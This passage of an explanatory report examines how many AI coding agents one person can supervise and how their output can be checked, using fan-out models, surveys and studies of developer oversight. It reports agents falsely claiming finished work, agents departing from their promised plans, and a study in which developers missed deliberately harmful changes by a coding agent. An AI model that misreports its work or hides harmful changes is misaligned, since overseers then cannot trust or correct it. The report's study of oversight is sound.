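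Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler known to work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, the test could narrow down the files responsible. Each agent tested a different selection, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those pairs required another method.

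After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team had written 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, although it needed GCC's help with one start-up stage on ordinary PC processors. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fix several of the remaining problems.

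In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design matters more when AI automates coding.

The speed-up is again unknown. A single agent would have needed 32 weeks if no agent had ever waited or repeated another's work, but the kernel bug shows that agents did repeat work. The two weeks also leave out much of Carlini's own contribution. He put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment, and adding more agents would not by itself have produced the benefit of the GCC method.

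### Larger projects since then

By mid-2026, Cursor had redesigned its system and tested it by having the agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares the old and new systems using the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system's databases answered 73 to 85 per cent of the test queries correctly, compared with 11 to 77 per cent for the old system's. All the new system's databases later reached 100 per cent.

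The runs with the Grok 4.5 model show why activity is a poor measure of speed. In two hours, the old system saved 68,000 sets of code changes, about 70 times as many as the new one. But it produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents changed the same file, and planners unaware of one another created three packages for the same database language.

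To prevent this, planners in the new system record design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves conflicts between workers. When a file gets too large, the system blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner and a cheaper model for the workers, both the old and new systems eventually passed all the tests. The old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908, so measuring productivity by lines written would make the worse system look more than six times as productive.

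The cost ranged from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 “on their own”, which cost $5,153 and $20,057 respectively, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. These may not be single-agent runs, since “on their own” could also mean that one model filled every role. Cursor graded them only informally, so they don't show whether a single agent would have done as well.

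The Decoder also reports on a project closer to everyday software work. Sixty-four instances of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the rewriting of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

### Does ordinary work divide as well?

Yan objects that the browser, the compiler and similar demonstrations have a simple success criterion that agents can verify, which most real software lacks. Carlini supports this when he stresses that the tests have to be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. A bug that a test can detect is also easy to hand to one agent. A task like "make the booking page less confusing" is harder to divide, because each agent may have a different idea of what is confusing.

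Part of the objection doesn't apply to the SQLite project, because its agents never saw the tests that Cursor used for grading. But they had 835 pages describing what the program should do. Few companies have such a complete description of software they haven't built yet, and the time spent writing one would be part of the undivided work.

In another Cursor project, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own editor code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new code passed early checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At that rate, reading the added lines once would take one person about 110 to 220 hours, or roughly three to six working weeks.

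## How many agents can one person supervise?

A person who runs several agents has to answer their questions, notice when they go wrong and deal with their results, usually one agent at a time. Researchers in the 2000s studied a similar problem, in which one operator controls several robots or drones. Their model gives a rough limit on how many agents a person can keep usefully at work, but it needs some changes for agents that write code.

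### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. Their starting point is that a robot becomes less effective the longer its operator ignores it. The neglect time, NT, is how long the operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to get it back on course. While one robot works alone, the operator can help NT/IT others, so the fan-out is

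FO = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works usefully for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep 12/3 + 1 = 5 such agents working, a fan-out of 5. If the person also needs a minute to recall what each agent was doing, each intervention takes 4 minutes and the fan-out falls to 12/4 + 1 = 4. If the person then spends another 6 minutes reviewing the agent's changes, each intervention takes 10 minutes and the fan-out falls to 12/10 + 1 = 2.2.

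These numbers are upper limits because they leave the person no free time. Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that the formula also assumes that machines ask for help one after another, and that the operator responds at once and always attends to the right machine.

In practice, two agents may finish at the same moment, so one has to wait. Suppose each of the five agents still works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention on average, but both times vary at random. A standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) then gives an average of 3.2 agents working, 0.8 receiving attention and 1 waiting. With perfect timing, 4 would be working. The person has nothing to do for a fifth of the time, when no agent needs help.

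### What the operator experiments found

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. They gave each participant 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured how many were active on average. Simple robots stopped at every obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get past it, and planning robots worked out a route around nearby obstacles.

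| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles and a low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both raised the fan-out, and a screen that required scrolling lowered it. These results come from short races with cash prizes, which were offered because some participants in earlier trials had made little effort. People probably could not manage as many robots for a whole working day.

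Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly because most of it is thinking. They divide it into four parts: monitoring the robots and choosing one, recalling its situation, solving its problem, and giving it a command. Monitoring and recall should take longer when there are more robots. The results with bouncing robots fit this. The calculated effort per intervention was 2.53 when the fan-out was 1.62, and 3.51 when it was 4.44. So each additional robot also means the others take slightly more effort to supervise, which the formula leaves out.

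Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In one experiment, twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones. After selecting a drone with a problem, they took an average of 82 seconds to deal with it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem.

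Including these waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. In the harder session, participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

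Only three people used each version, and everyone had four drones, so the percentages are rough estimates. Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below that level would reduce the fan-outs in the coding example from 5 to 3.5 and from 2.2 to 1.5.

### Why coding agents differ from drones

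A drone may fly into danger if it waits too long, but waiting for an answer usually only delays a coding agent's work. A developer can therefore start more agents than the fan-out allows and accept that some will be idle.

It is harder to tell when a coding agent's neglect time is over, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can keep writing code, whereas the robots in the maze stopped when they were stuck. The agent's own reports may not help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 41 per cent of whom said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

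Coding tasks also vary more. The drones in the experiment were identical, but one coding agent may be fixing a web page while another changes a database. Nehme and Cummings note that switching between different tasks takes extra time, and that how much depends on the combination of tasks.

Finally, coding agents produce work that someone may have to read, and longer runs usually produce more of it. In the example above, each minute of unattended work required half a minute of review. If that ratio stays the same, and questions and switching still take 4 minutes per cycle, the formula becomes

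FO = NT/(4 + 0.5 NT) + 1.

An agent that works alone for 12 minutes gives a fan-out of 2.2, as before. The fan-out rises to 2.8 for an hour and 2.97 for eight hours, but it never reaches 3, however long the agent works alone. More capable agents can raise this limit only if they need less review per minute of work.

### How many sessions developers run

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research, half of them PhD interns, who regularly ran several AI coding sessions at once. On average, they spent 45 per cent of their coding time with several sessions, 49 per cent with one and 6 per cent without AI. They typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one developer also described giving small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

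The developers usually started another session because they were waiting for the first. But supervising the extra sessions soon filled the waiting time. One developer who ran five or six things at once was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

These developers are not typical. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59 per cent of respondents used any agents at work, up from 31 per cent in 2025. People who use several agents also seem to be the heaviest users. Of those with several specialised agents, 85 per cent used them daily, compared with 54 per cent of those with a single agent.

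### Five practices for parallel work

All 14 developers said that coordinating and monitoring their sessions took effort. Long and colleagues grouped the ways they dealt with this into five practices:

- Planning: they split large goals into tasks and often chose one to watch closely. Before starting an agent, they wrote down the relevant files, the constraints and what would count as success.
- Isolating: 11 of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not change the same code. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other.
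- Logging: seven kept text files of decisions and results, which they used to refresh their own memory and to brief later sessions. Without such notes, one developer forgot what the first agent was supposed to do while dealing with the second.
- Observing: ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. The others switched between full-screen windows.
- Triaging: they decided which agent to deal with next by looking for finished work, questions, errors and unexpected delays. Questions and errors needed a quick response, but developers were especially likely to miss them.

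The first two practices reduce the number of problems during the work. Logging shortens the time needed to recall a session. The last two practices shorten the wait before someone notices that an agent needs help, which was also the longest wait in the drone experiment.

### What a dashboard changed

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a program that works alongside a developer's usual tools to support these practices. It looks for dependencies in a list of tasks and suggests which tasks agents can do at the same time. It also records and summarises what each agent does. A dashboard shows each task as a card, which turns yellow and blinks when the agent has a question.

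Sixteen Microsoft researchers and engineers tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Most had little experience running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks, called tickets, in one application with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes to complete six tickets in another application without it. Half began with ParallelPilot, and everyone used GitHub Copilot's coding agents both times. They answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

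| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Largest number of agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
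| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Ticket throughput rose by 63 per cent, while the peak number of agents rose by about one, or 41 per cent. Participants therefore probably benefited from better planning and quicker responses as well as from running more agents. The true gain in throughput may be larger, because people who finished all six tickets early had no more to work on.

Some of the gain may have come from training. Before using ParallelPilot, participants watched a five-minute video about the program and the five practices. Six of the eight who used it first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it. A developer might get part of the benefit just by asking an agent which tasks depend on each other or affect the same files.

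Participants in the experiment also did not have to review code or merge changes, which is some of the slowest work, so the 63 per cent applies only to getting agents to implement the tickets. In the fan-out example, leaving out review raised the number of agents from 2.2 to 4.

The last two rows of the table show no statistically significant change. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement, though it did find clear differences in tracking effort and awareness. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

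The interviews suggest some reasons. The dashboard showed whether an agent was busy or had stopped, but not whether its approach was right. Some participants had also learned about the work by checking each session themselves, which they did less often with the dashboard. One was "less likely to ask follow-up questions" or inspect the work deeply. Another preferred the ordinary tools and was "scared of giving up control".

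### Switching and fatigue

In *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale*, Rios describes how a single notification can disrupt a review. A developer is studying why a change affects three database tables when a notification arrives that another agent has finished. After twenty minutes with that agent, the developer returns to the first review and can't remember why the change affects three tables. The developer has lost time both recalling the second task and reconstructing the first.

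Before they tried ParallelPilot, 14 of the 16 participants told Long and colleagues that switching between sessions was mentally taxing. Eleven had missed changes in an agent's status, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions.

Running agents in parallel can also remove the pauses in a developer's day. Tornhill argues in *Compressed Cognition* that writing code by hand limited how quickly programmers had to make decisions and gave them time to recover in between. Decisions come faster with agents, so a developer can type less and still be more tired.

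The survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September 2026, supports this. In it, 83 per cent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 58 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Half both reported a reduced workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers who had more difficulty monitoring agents while doing other things were more likely to say agents had made their work less satisfying. The correlation was moderate (0.34) and doesn't show whether one caused the other.

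There is similar evidence from outside software. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers about mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI. Of those who used AI, 14 per cent had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). The share was 18 per cent in software engineering (ITPro, *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*).

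Particle News' *AI brain fry emerges* adds that workers rated their own productivity higher with each additional tool up to three, and lower beyond that. Three is similar to the number of sessions that developers typically run, but a tool is not the same as an agent, and people can misjudge their own productivity.

### Setting a limit or adding an orchestrator

Some developers deliberately run fewer agents than they could. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) stops at about three or four, because three well-reviewed tasks produce more usable code than six that get half the attention they need. Part of the strain of supervision is knowing that an agent nobody has checked for twenty minutes may be going wrong. Osmani also reports Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel can leave a person worn out for the day by 11 a.m.

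Osmani sets a time limit before starting any agents and chooses tasks to fit it. A two-hour session might include three tasks that each take 30 minutes to review. The reviews add up to an hour and a half, three-quarters of the session's length.

The number of agents one person can supervise can change quickly. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) recalls running no more than two agents in March 2026, when a third seemed like too much to track. By June, Duthu sometimes ran a dozen and felt less stressed than with two, but reviewing code had become the bottleneck. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show whether the review was as thorough as before.

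Others have an orchestrator coordinate the agents. With a hierarchy of orchestrators like Groth's, a person doesn't have to monitor every session or decide which one to open next.

An orchestrator saves less time on review than on questions and switching. In the example with 10 minutes of attention per cycle, questions take 3 minutes, switching takes 1 and review takes 6. Suppose an orchestrator removes the switching and answers two-thirds of the questions. The person still spends 1 minute on questions and 6 on review, so the fan-out rises only from 2.2 to 12/7 + 1 = 2.7. It can rise much further if the orchestrator also reviews the code, but then the person must rely on the orchestrator's judgement.

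### What raises the number

An agent that can work reliably for longer helps its supervisor most when its results are quick to check. The planning robots in the maze needed help less often than the simple ones, and their operators could use more than three times as many robots. But they did not have to inspect every step of the route afterwards. A coding agent that works alone for a day saves its supervisor many interruptions, but may leave a day's worth of changes to review.

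How many agents one person can supervise depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the agents' ability. With fewer obstacles, the same planning robots reached a fan-out of 9 instead of 5. Osmani similarly finds that supervising two agents working on new design problems is more tiring than supervising four doing well-defined migrations of existing code to a different system.

Independent tasks take less attention to supervise because the person doesn't have to remember how they affect one another or reconcile their results. The 20 cloud sessions in Long and colleagues' interviews worked on small, separate tasks.

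A supervisor can also make decisions in advance. In one of Long and colleagues' examples, an agent writing a program to import data and retry failed records has to ask whether the program should eventually skip a record that keeps failing or stop the import. The supervisor could have avoided the question by adding a sentence to the original instructions.

Writing instructions takes time too. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take more effort than the robot saved.

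Suppose a coding agent works for an hour and asks five questions. The person spends 3 minutes answering each question and 1 minute switching tasks, for a total of 20 minutes, so the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. If the person instead spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 1 minute switching at the start, and this prevents four of the questions, the total falls to 15 minutes and the fan-out rises to 5. The person also gets longer periods without interruption, which the formula doesn't count.

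### Why busy agents are not enough

Fan-out measures how many machines are active, and it can rise while they get less done. Olsen and Wood also varied the speed of their robots. Operators kept an average of 4.44 bouncing robots active at the lowest speed, but only 1.62 at five times that speed. If the active robots moved at their set speed, the smaller, faster group covered about 1.8 times as much ground per minute. A developer could likewise supervise more agents by choosing slower ones.

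The number also rises when the supervisor checks less. If the person in the orchestrator example stops reviewing code, only 1 minute of questions remains in each cycle, and the fan-out rises from 2.7 to 13. The agents are as busy as before, but the person no longer knows whether the work is correct.

Oversight requires the person to know what the agents are doing, judge the work and intervene in time. ParallelPilot clearly helped participants know what their agents were doing, but it did not clearly improve their sense of control or their success in redirecting agents. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often. These developers did not compensate with more safeguards, such as restricting what the agents could access.

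A more useful limit is the number of agents whose work the supervisor can still judge. Osmani suggests starting with one fewer agent than feels right and watching the quality of the reviews. A developer who becomes less sure about the code they are accepting during a session has reached their limit for that session, even if they could keep more agents busy.

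## How well can the output of many agents be checked?

A person has to read at least some of an agent's work to judge it, but agents write much faster than people read. Even one agent working without a break produces more text than a careful reader can keep up with.

### One reader and one agent

Adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Brysbaert (2019), whose *How many words do we read per minute?* combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants. At three quarters of a word per token, this is

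238 / 60 / 0.75 = 5.3 tokens a second.

The rates for agents come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a record of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. In the median step, Claude produced 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9. A person would therefore take about nine times as long to read all of Claude's output as Claude took to write it, and about six times as long for Codex's.

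Long and colleagues also compare these rates with human reading, but the rates apply only while a model is writing. Agents spend about 60 per cent of their working time waiting for tools. Over the whole record, the agents produced 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours of work, or about 19 a second. Some of those tokens are reasoning, which both products encrypt in their logs. Reasoning made up 41 per cent of Codex's output. If Claude's share was similar, the agents produced about 11 readable tokens a second.

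| What the person tries to read | Tokens per second from one agent | Agents one reader can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, while Claude is writing | 46.8 | 0.11 |
| Everything, while Codex is writing | 33.9 | 0.16 |
| Everything, averaged over writing and tool use | 19 | 0.28 |
| The same without the reasoning | 11 | 0.48 |
| Only the code submitted (assumed to be a tenth of all output) | 1.9 | 2.8 |

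A person reading all day could keep up with more than one agent only in the last row. Someone who reads for half the day could keep up with 1.4 agents in that row.

The average request in these sessions took 4.3 minutes and produced roughly 4,700 tokens, which take 15 minutes to read. Long and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic, about 3,200 words per task, or 13 minutes of reading.

Code is also harder to read than ordinary prose. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused reader can read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while an agent can produce 140 to 200 meaningful lines in the same time. The estimate comes from a developer's blog rather than an experiment, but it also suggests that a single agent writes much faster than a person can read.

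### What a sample can catch

One person supervising ten agents can read less than 3 per cent of what they write, and so needs some way of choosing what to read.

Reading a small random sample of changes can reveal faults that agents often repeat, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous mistake. Suppose the agents submit 100 changes and the supervisor reads ten at random. If 20 of the changes have the same fault, such as ignoring error messages, the supervisor has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one change would delete customer records, the chance of seeing it is 10 per cent.

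Choosing what to review by risk works better, as long as the supervisor can tell which changes are risky. Changes to payment code deserve more attention than changes to a font. But an agent asked to fix a font may also edit the payment code, so it is safer to judge risk by which files changed than by how the agent describes its work.

Automated tests can cover all 100 changes, but they only find faults that someone thought to test for.

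### How developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. All used agents at work, 12 of them every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The paper describes four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work.

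The first is control set in advance. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept improving a file that explains the project to the agent. Others left the default settings alone, and several felt they had little control over how an agent worked. One likely reason is that most put their instructions in individual prompts instead of a permanent file.

Developers also planned the work with the agent, revising its plan and dividing the task into small pieces that they could test separately. When one agent kept misunderstanding the task, its developer wrote the most important piece of code by hand. Another developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. It was hard to know how much detail to give, because the agent has to guess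 at whatever is left out, but spelling out too much can take more effort than the agent saves.

Developers rarely monitored a working agent beyond glancing at its activity or noticing that a run was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Correcting an agent partway through a task was also unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

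The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it had finished. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use for long.

Reviewing was slow partly because developers found it harder to understand code they had not written. They also felt they had to read everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, reading a 600-line change once takes 15 to 30 minutes. If the change needs three corrections and the developer rereads all of it each time, the review takes one to two hours.

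As a person adds agents, the work for the four forms of oversight doesn't all grow at the same rate. Ten agents on one project can share the same file of instructions, so writing it takes no longer than it would for one agent. But each task needs its own plan, and each change needs its own review.

### Four shortcuts

The developers could not check everything thoroughly. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that they relied on four shortcuts in their reviews:

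- Trusting the plan: developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. That is a risky assumption, because about a third of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined in CooperBench occurred when an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- Trusting the tests: developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. Someone then has to read the tests just as carefully, especially if an agent wrote them.
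- Skimming: developers looked over function names, summaries and the agent's explanations. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moves through a large change. A diagram is quick to check, but it can contain the same mistakes as the agent's other accounts of its work.
- Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas: one developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. Another gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar.

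The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it means that people trust agents most where they are least able to judge them.

Using several shortcuts together doesn't necessarily help. If an agent misunderstands a request, its plan, code, tests and summary can all contain the same misunderstanding, so a developer who compares them finds nothing wrong.

*Coding With “Enemy”* (Ye, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study with more than 100 participants, found that 94 per cent of developers failed to notice deliberately harmful changes by their coding agent.

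Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so monitoring them while they work is probably more useful than it was then, and the shortcuts are more tempting.

### More changes or more finished work?

Many figures on AI in software development measure how much code agents write. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve the AI-generated code.

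In open-source software, developers and agents submit changes as pull requests, which a person responsible for the project can accept or reject. The website AI World calculated from trends in early 2026 that within a year agents would be writing more pull requests than people, although it said this seemed unrealistic.

Some of the extra work gets finished. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar in which organisations using Cursor's agent merged 26 per cent more changes than organisations that didn't use it. According to Long and colleagues, Cursor reports that one customer doubled its weekly pull requests by running agents in parallel. But a merge shows only that somebody accepted the change. The count doesn't show whether a team merged more because its agents wrote good code, because its reviewers worked faster or because its reviewers stopped reading carefully.

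Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". The 88 per cent figure does not show how carefully people reviewed the changes, because steering a change could mean reading for an hour or writing one sentence at the start.

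*More Code, More Chaos* (Sev, 2026) describes how reviewing changed for one engineering team after seven months with AI tools. Three engineers used to work on the same feature and review one another's changes. Now they may work on three different features, so each reviewer first has to find out what the change is for. The team has more changes to review, and each review takes longer. This is one manager's impression, without measurements, but the same could easily happen wherever agents let people work more independently.

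In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the technology journalist Hale (2026) also describes reviewing as the next bottleneck. Suppose a team can review 20 changes a day, and adding agents raises its submissions from 15 a day to 25. Finished changes rise from 15 to 20 a day, and the other five join a queue. After 20 working days, 100 changes are waiting, and some no longer fit the current code. Adding still more agents would only lengthen the queue.

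To stop the queue from growing, reviewers would have to spend a fifth less time on each change. They could do this by having agents submit smaller or clearer changes, or by reading less of each one. To tell which had happened, the team would have to count the faults that users find later, as well as the changes submitted and merged.

The TraceLab sessions suggest that agents already spend much of their time waiting for people. Even when Zhu and colleagues capped each pause at an hour, human pauses made up 64 per cent of session time. This doesn't measure review time, because a person may be reading, working on something else or taking a break during a pause. Half of the pauses lasted 1.4 minutes or less, and a person can read about 330 words in 1.4 minutes. Many of the agents' answers were short, so quick replies don't prove that people were skipping the output.

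### A reviewer with a clean context

If people can't read everything, another agent might do some of the checking. Cognition's reviewer agent, Devin Review, examines code written by its coding agent, Devin. Yan reports that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58 per cent of them severe, such as logic errors, unhandled cases and security weaknesses. The two agents resolve most of the severe bugs before a person opens the pull request.

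Cognition found that this works best when the reviewer starts with a clean context. The reviewer sees the changes but not the conversation or work that produced them, and it looks up anything else it needs in the code.

Yan gives two reasons for the benefit. First, the reviewer avoids context rot because it reads a short text without the coding agent's long history. Second, the reviewer has not seen the user's instructions, so it has no reason to accept them. For example, if a user asked for an insecure way of storing passwords, the coding agent may follow the instruction, but the reviewer is free to object.

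A reviewer that doesn't know the instructions also can't tell whether the code does what the user wanted. It may report a deliberate choice as a bug or ask for something outside the task. Devin therefore uses its knowledge of the conversation to decide which findings to act on. This prevents some unnecessary work, but it also lets the agent dismiss a report of its own mistake. A person could check for this by reading only the severe findings that Devin rejected, which should be much less to read than the code.

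### How many bugs remain?

Yan doesn't say how many bugs the reviewer missed, so the figure of two bugs per pull request doesn't show how good it is. Two bugs would be about 90 per cent of the total if pull requests contained 2.2 on average, but only 20 per cent if they contained ten. Yan also gives no false alarm rate and no comparison with Devin checking its own work in the same context, which would show how much the clean context helps.

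A team could estimate how many bugs were missed by having two reviewers work separately. Suppose the first finds 6 bugs and the second finds 5, including 3 of the first reviewer's 6. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first one's bugs. If it also found half of all bugs, there are 10 in total. Together the reviewers found 8 different bugs, so about 2 remain.

This method works only if the two reviewers tend to miss different bugs. If the code contains 10 more bugs that neither can recognise, the estimate is still 10. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to miss the same bugs.

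Yan is not very worried about this, because an agent has no ego to protect, while a person reviewing their own work may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Yan expects any remaining shared bias to come from training, which is now high quality. The point about ego is reasonable, and finding two bugs per change shows that a model can catch some of its own mistakes. But a clean context can only remove errors that came from the earlier context. If the model learned a wrong fact about a software library in training, the writer and the reviewer will both have the same error.

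Suppose the coding agent makes 100 mistakes, 30 of which come from beliefs the reviewer shares. Each review finds 60 per cent of the other 70.

| Mistakes remaining | Same model reviews each time | Reviewers without shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 100 |
| After one review | 58 | 40 |
| After two | 41 | 16 |
| After three | 34 | 6 |

However many times the same model reviews the code, 30 mistakes remain. The right-hand column is too optimistic for real models, since models from different companies can also share false beliefs. But it shows why a review by another company's model may help more than a second review by the same model. Tests, which run the code instead of judging it, can also expose a false belief that all the models share.

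### When should the reviewing stop?

Yan writes that Devin and its reviewer often go through several rounds and find new bugs in each, which can take a long time. This may mean that the first review missed a lot, that the fixes introduced new bugs, or that the reviewer reports something whenever it is asked to look.

In the example above, the same model finds 42 mistakes in its first review, 17 in its second and 7 in its third, so each round is less useful than the last. The number of false alarms may not fall, though. If every review also raises five false alarms, they make up about a tenth of the findings in the first round and two-fifths in the third. Acting on a false alarm uses tokens and can damage code that worked.

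A loop between two agents needs a stopping rule. It could end when a review finds no severe problems, or after perhaps three rounds. If the agents still disagree then, a person should see the disagreement, because it often concerns a question neither agent can settle, such as what the user wanted.

Reviewer agents can save people a lot of rereading. If the agents make two of the three corrections to the 600-line change before a person opens it, the person reads the code twice instead of four times, which takes 30 to 60 minutes instead of one to two hours. The first reading takes as long as before. Sev's team uses an AI reviewer called CodeRabbit partly to help with this, because it can add background from the team's task tracker to each review. The engineers like it so far.

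People may read code less carefully once they know an agent has checked it. They would then use a favourable review as a shortcut, as they do a passing test, and nobody would look for the mistakes that the writer and the reviewer share.

### Which agent caused the failure?

When a team of agents produces a wrong result, someone has to find out which agent went wrong before they can correct its instructions or stop it from repeating the mistake. They have to search several histories, rather than the one a single agent would have, and the cause may be information that one agent didn't pass to another.

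It isn't always clear which agent is responsible for an error. If a subagent relied on an old page and named a former director as the current one, but the orchestrator had not told it to check dates, either agent could have prevented the error.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) settle such cases by assigning responsibility to the agent that took the earliest step that, if done correctly, would have turned failure into success. By that rule, the orchestrator is responsible for the error involving the departed director if better instructions would have been enough to prevent it.

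Researchers collected failure records from 127 teams of agents, had people mark the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and asked language models to identify both. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

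Even a method that is right about half the time can save some work. Suppose a team has four agents, and a person needs 20 minutes to read one agent's record and can recognise the fault on reading it. Searching in random order takes 2.5 records on average, or 50 minutes. If the person starts with the agent that the method names, the average is

0.535 × 1 + 0.465 × 3 = 1.9 records,

or about 39 minutes. This is a modest saving, and the method is far too unreliable to decide by itself which agent to stop or retrain.

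Better records would help more. If every name on the list of directors is recorded with the subagent that found it, the source page and the page's date, a simple program can pick out the names from old pages, and the person can trace each one without reading any agent's full history. In software, Git can record which session changed each line. That identifies the agent that wrote a faulty line, but not the agent whose message or instruction led to it, so a team also needs to keep the agents' messages.

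## Are many narrow agents easier to control than one general agent?

Finding the agent that caused a failure helps prevent a repeat, but it doesn't undo the damage. A more cautious approach is to give each agent so little work and access that no single mistake can be very serious. Computer security has long worked this way, and in 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed something similar for advanced AI as a whole.

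### Drexler's services

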